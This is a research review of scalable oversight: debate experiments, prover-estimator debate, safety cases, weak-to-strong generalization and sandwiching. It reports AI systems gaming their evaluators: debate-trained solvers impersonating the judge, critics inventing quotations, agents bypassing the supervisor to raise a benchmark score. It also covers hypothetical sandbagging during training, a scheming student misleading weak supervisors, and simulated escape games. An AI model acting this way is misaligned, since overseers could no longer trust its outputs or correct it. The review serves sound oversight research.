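Most tests use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 words. Only the debaters can read the passage, which stands in for a difference in ability between them and the judge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), human writers argued once for a right or wrong answer, and judges had 90 seconds to read both arguments and some extracts. Judges did not do significantly better with the arguments than with the extracts alone. Grey and Segerie attribute this to the lack of rebuttals, but judges still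 did no better when the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022).

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear gain from debate, in a setup where judges could ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they liked. It also changed the comparison, measuring debate against consultancy, in which one debater argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. With human debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time in debates and 74 percent in consultancies. With GPT-4 in the debaters' place, they were right 78 percent of the time in debates and 80 percent in consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

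The judges were people whether the debaters were human or GPT-4, so CeSIA is wrong to describe the GPT-4 result as a failure of weak language models to judge strong ones. The weak point was GPT-4's debating. It quoted the story less than half as densely as human debaters did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3 percent for people. It was also worse than people at arguing for wrong answers, which made consultancy look better.

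Khan and colleagues (2024) made the AI debaters more persuasive. Their models wrote several versions of each argument and improved them with critiques, and a second model picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time and AI judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent when they saw no arguments. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

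The consultancy half of that result is less solid. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, said that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. If the consultant is wrong half the time, such a judge scores

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 percent,

which is no better than tossing a coin. Almost any protocol would beat that.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weak models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the passage, but results on the other tasks were mixed. The gain that Khan and colleagues found also disappeared when judges could read the passage. CeSIA reports Kenton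 and colleagues' findings with "We find", but Grey and Segerie did not run the experiments.

Across these experiments, debate therefore helped most clearly when debaters quoted text that the judge couldn't see. The experiments give much weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the text but can't follow the reasoning, which may be the position of a person overseeing a more capable AI system.

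### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he knows which half of the range has the wrong count. A dishonest debater can avoid losing this way by splitting a false argument so that one part must be wrong but neither side can tell which. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments.

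Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. If the opponent can point to the bad step, the judge needs to check only that one. If not, the judge has to sample, and 20 steps picked at random include the flaw with probability 20/1,000, or 2 percent. For an even chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 500. Twenty clean checks are also almost worthless as evidence, because a sound argument always passes them and the flawed one passes 98 percent of the time. A judge who started out 50 percent sure that the argument was flawed would still be

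0.98 / (1 + 0.98) ≈ 49.5 percent sure.

CeSIA's example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors. A dishonest debater can deny this by making two claims, that it has no factors below some number X and that it has none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest one would have to find a factor to show which, and there is no known fast method for that.

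Theorists have since proposed two remedies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a game that an honest debater can win with limited computing power. However, debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge, so they can no longer focus on just the disputed part.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the zooming and changed the opponent's job:

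1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

Alice's reward grows with the error in Bob's probability, provided that she got the direction of the error right. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, he gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his error is only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next two rounds, his error falls to 0.01 and then 0.001, so she gets very little reward for obfuscation.

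This also works against honest provers when their arguments are fragile, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. A conclusion that follows the majority of studies, two thirds of which agree, has ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, and longer chains are less stable. If every argument for a true claim is unstable, Bob can defeat the claim, so the game errs towards rejecting true claims. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that the argument leads to. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

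### What a safety case would need

Grey and Segerie have a passage headed "What is the Safety Case for Debate?", but it is a list of hoped-for benefits. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

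- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only rarely.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster.

Each claim depends on something unproven. The first requires evidence that the model did not hold back winning arguments during training to avoid having them reinforced, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence. The second requires a game without obfuscated arguments, and human judges who are reliable on the small questions at the end. To make the fourth plausible, Buhl and colleagues put the agent in a data centre with no outside connection, reset it regularly, and exclude questions that involve value judgements. Excluding those questions leaves out many of the fuzzy tasks the chapter is about. They say a strong argument of this kind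 is not yet possible.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the broader objection that alignment researchers tend to write safety cases to justify a finished system, while safety engineers use them throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most others, since the sketch covers both training and use.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters

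CeSIA says that training debaters by self-play, in which one model learns by playing both sides, "has not yet been empirically verified". Anthropic had described some earlier work in a progress update in autumn 2023, and a fuller test came two months after the chapter's last revision. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model to debate QuALITY questions before a judge that they had trained to be well calibrated. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but training consultants did not make it more accurate. This judge, too, saw only the quotes that the debaters chose.

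In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind removed that restriction. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the trained model solved the problem and another criticised the solution.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but then stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed

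(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent of the gap.

The higher peak is a small gain. Staying there matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

By late in training, however, the critics rarely confirmed correct solutions, although they were instructed to. They often picked at the wording of the problem instead. In early runs they won almost every debate by writing at length, until the team limited their critiques to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, they invented quotations. The team thinks debate training will teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The experiment therefore supports using debate to get better answers, but not the hope that it makes debaters honest.

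In a side experiment, critics trained with the correct answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but were slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. On 28 hard questions in coding, logic and formal mathematics, adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting for stronger critiques barely improved accuracy further. In the DeepMind experiments, however, an untrained critic was no better than no critic, possibly because full training gives the solver far more opportunity to find a fixed critic's blind spots.

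Prover-estimator debate has done worse in practice so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used it to train models on QuALITY questions and found that the debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information. They attribute this not only to scale but also to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can reach. However, their debaters had only one billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about how capable models would do.

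### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some judges and not others. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so no model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong. In consultancy, the solver defended its own answer unopposed. The score was macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the work themselves.

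| Debater and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy, in points | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

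The first three gains are statistically significant, though the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking the solutions itself. In the last two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less when it had a critique. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell whether these factors or the models' general ability explain the results.

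*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's own account, describes two cases that show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s, and it rejected a request only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so with n = 3 the program would wrongly accept s = 3, when the minimum is 5. The judge worked this through and changed its verdict. In the other case, the critic correctly said that a program failed at n = 0. The gpt-oss judge accepted the program anyway, writing that the code handled zero separately, which it did not.

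Removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference to these verdicts. The useful part was a single critique, which is closer to the assistance Saunders and colleagues studied than to the long exchanges the PSPACE theorem relies on. Rebuttals may still matter in training, since they helped in the DeepMind experiments when the judge was especially weak.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing debate on a sample of solved problems before relying on it. The test should show whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Such a sample is easy to get for code, but for research plans someone would first have to establish which plans are good.

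## Weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching experiments

Debate and the chapter's other methods try to improve the overseer's judgement, while weak-to-strong generalization trains the model on flawed judgement and relies on the model to generalize correctly. This can work if the model already has the knowledge it needs. CeSIA's *Weak-to-Strong (W2S)* gives the example of medical advice. GPT-4's training data includes a great many medical papers, but its first phase of training only taught it to predict the next word. The overseer therefore only has to get it to use the medical knowledge it already has.

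The section proposes testing this on "narrowly superhuman" models, which do a task better than some people but not better than experts, so experts can still tell which answers are right.

### Measuring how much a student recovers

Most experiments use a small model in place of the human overseer:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included.
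3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 76 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (76 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.8. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

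PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78 percent and a ceiling of 80, each point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises this concern about its own test of 500 mathematics problems, where the supervisor scored 11.4 percent and the ceiling was 19.6. On a test of that size, a score of 15 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, or 0.2 of PGR. A larger test of 5,000 problems gave similar results.

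### Results on language, chess and human preferences

CeSIA explains this set-up but reports no results from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) ran the original experiments at OpenAI and described them in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The tasks came from 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles, and the data for ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies people prefer.

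| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Best method | Effect on PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on conversations without ratings | Up by about 10 to 20 points |

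The confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues report only for the language tasks, lets the student trust itself when it disagrees with its supervisor. Let f be the probability that the student gives to "yes", w the supervisor's probability, and f̂ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Training minimizes

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

where CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for differing from the target, and α is the weight on the student's own answer. This amounts to training the student towards (1 − α)w + αf̂. Suppose the student gives 0.9 and the supervisor 0.3. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student mostly keeps its view.

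The method also reinforces the student's confident mistakes, and it made results worse on some datasets. Using it requires a rough estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that half the answers were "yes", and set the rounding threshold to match.

OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), led with the language result, in which a GPT-2-level supervisor brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. The reward modeling result was the worst of the three, but it matters more for oversight because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They did not train a model against one of these reward models, which would have shown whether the model could exploit the reward model's errors.

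The chess experiments also reveal a weakness of PGR. Some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did with no extra training. PGR can't show that the weak labels made these students worse, because it measures progress from the supervisor's score rather than the student's original score.

### Copied errors

CeSIA warns that a strong model might imitate its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw some of this. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modeling and 15 in the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

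Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human supervisors. Small models' mistakes seem to be hard for large models to predict, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes because they learn from human text. Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

Theory helps to explain why copying matters so much. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a family of results that resemble Pythagoras's theorem. In the simplest case, the student chooses from a convex set of functions that includes the correct one, and

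error(student) ≤ error(supervisor) − misfit(student, supervisor),

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student flexible enough to copy every label has a misfit of zero, and the theorem then guarantees no gain.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the harmful mistakes a student copies to patterns that the student can learn with its main internal features but the supervisor can't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with newer open-weight models and found that students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors, since a student can't correct mistakes they share.

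All of this concerns honest mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a supervisor's misaligned aims could also pass to the student, but its experiments did not test this.

### What pre-training has to supply

The chapter's second caveat is that the task needs to have appeared, at least indirectly, in the student's pre-training data, the large body of raw data it first learns from. GPT-4's pre-training data probably included questions like those in the language tests and certainly included chess games. Superhuman abilities may never appear in such data.

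Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise vision models that had learned from images without labels. PGR was still about 40 to 60 percent, which suggests that weak labels can bring out a model's knowledge even if it was not trained on direct examples.

The knowledge does have to be there, however. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pre-training of two families of open models. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors, and success appeared only as pre-training progressed. They also analysed a much simpler model with parameters w, where the correct parameters are v. Near v, the gradient g of the average loss on weak labels satisfies

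⟨g, w − v⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v‖² − φ‖w − v‖,

where μ measures the pull towards the truth and φ limits the supervisor's bias. The right-hand side is positive only while the distance ‖w − v‖ is greater than φ/μ. Training therefore improves the student up to a point that the supervisor's bias determines, and more labels of the same kind don't guarantee anything better. Without pre-training, the student starts too far from v for this to apply, and in this model it fails even with correct labels.

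### The size of the gap

CeSIA's third caveat is that the approach assumes progress will be gradual enough for researchers to solve problems on moderately superhuman models first. Experiments on current models can't show how much time there will be, but some show whether a smaller gap between supervisor and student helps. The results vary by task. For a given chess supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, but on language tasks it rose. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the two models were closer in size.

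If supervision works better when the capability gap is small, developers could use a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. This approach helped in chess, but in early tests it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling, where a way to bridge the gap would be most useful.

### AI agents improve the score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents find better training methods. The supervisor and student were small open models from the Qwen family. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total across the copies, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents had not used to develop it. But the method produced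 no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

The agents could send any idea to a server that returned its PGR, which can only be calculated with the correct answers. They therefore relied on those answers to choose a method meant for cases where a real overseer wouldn't have them. Some agents also gamed the test. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, which bypassed the supervisor. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

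The fuller report on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. That seems right for problems that can be scored automatically, but most alignment problems can't be.

### Sandwiching

Weak-to-strong experiments use a model as the weak supervisor, while sandwiching experiments use people who aren't experts. The name "sandwiching" refers to the model's ability, which lies between the non-experts' and that of the experts who score the result. The experiments test methods the non-experts use to get good answers from the model without the experts' help.

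*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that CeSIA describes. The experiment used the simplest possible method, which was to have people chat with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, and it used answer keys in place of experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other answered QuALITY questions with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story.

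| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model far outperformed both the model alone and people without it. Many did so by cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question and restarting the conversation in between so that the model couldn't build on its earlier claims.

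CeSIA reports that the model alone outperformed people by a large margin on both tasks. On MMLU, this is true only with the best-of-20 method. With a simple prompt, the model and people tied. CeSIA also says that participants made the model "more 'aligned'", but they only talked to it, which didn't change the model.

The experiment was small, with five people in each group. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for doing too well alone, scoring 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY. Sandwiching requires people who need the help, but this also removed the two people most likely to show no benefit. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A real overseer would have to learn this without an answer key. Participants were also overconfident. When the group's vote was at its maximum confidence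 of 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time on MMLU and 88 percent on QuALITY.

### When experts can no longer score the result

CeSIA's premise that models outperform some people but not experts was true of GPT-4. AI models now outperform experts in parts of mathematics, so sandwiching experiments in those areas lack experts more capable than the model to evaluate it. Performance gap recovered (PGR) has the same problem, because measuring its ceiling requires correct answers. Proof checkers can replace experts only for formally stated results, not for judgements such as whether a line of research is promising.

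*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) suggests two kinds of test for such judgements. One keeps the original design but uses tasks on which experts are still reliable. The other uses research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff, so the testers know the outcomes but the training data doesn't include them. Both test oversight only on questions that people have been able to settle, so concluding that a method also works beyond human ability would still be an extrapolation.

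### Whether the two approaches support each other

CeSIA calls weak-to-strong generalization a complement to scalable oversight. Following Leike (2023), it suggests that people could judge some debates and a model could learn to extend those judgements to new ones. Oversight would also help verify that the model had generalized as intended. Combining the two is sensible, but it requires oversight that works despite a gap in ability between overseer and model.

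Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well it does. They had models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where the chance that an overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They used the fitted ratings to calculate how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability. The calculation allowed for intermediate steps, in which each trusted model oversees the next and every step has to succeed.

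Even with the best number of steps, the overseer caught a hidden killer in the party game Mafia 13.5 percent of the time, dealt with hidden flaws in code 10.0 percent of the time, and contained an AI in a simulated escape 9.4 percent of the time. It succeeded in debate 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The games are simplified, and the opponents were ordinary models told to deceive, so these figures don't predict how well real oversight would work. But they do cast doubt on the quality of the labels a student would receive. A student can learn from labels that are barely better than chance if the errors are random, but an opponent that causes the errors can make them systematic.

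Bowkis and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if no model tried to deceive anyone. Measuring how well a model has generalized to a task requires being able to evaluate that task, so validating generalization depends on oversight. But existing oversight methods have no good way to combine evidence that shares assumptions. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a model is not scheming, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the remaining chance of scheming is 1/1,025, or about 0.1 percent. If all ten rest on the same assumption and so count as one, it is 1/3. An overseer who wrongly treats the studies as independent could therefore approve a dangerous model with great confidence.

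Deliberate deception makes the dependence more one-sided. The chapter's overview lists a part on adversarial tests of oversight, but the chapter ends after sandwiching. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a forum post from December 2023, describes such tests as assuming that the strongest model works against the overseer in the most damaging way. The post predicts that some oversight techniques will pass but no weak-to-strong technique can. A scheming student could answer correctly wherever it expects the supervisor to notice mistakes and wrongly elsewhere, and the weak labels would not reveal the difference. The two approaches therefore complement each other mainly when the model is not scheming. Even for that case, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists efficient ways to combine them as future work.

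### Use by AI companies

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that no frontier AI company had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Some may use them without saying so, since companies don't publish everything about how they train models. Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 came close, but it was a single test of one method. The field is also small. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimated that it had the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers.

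Bodkin and colleagues think reviewers may be unable to keep up with the amount of AI-written code long before it becomes too hard for them to understand. AI systems already write most of the new code at the leading companies.
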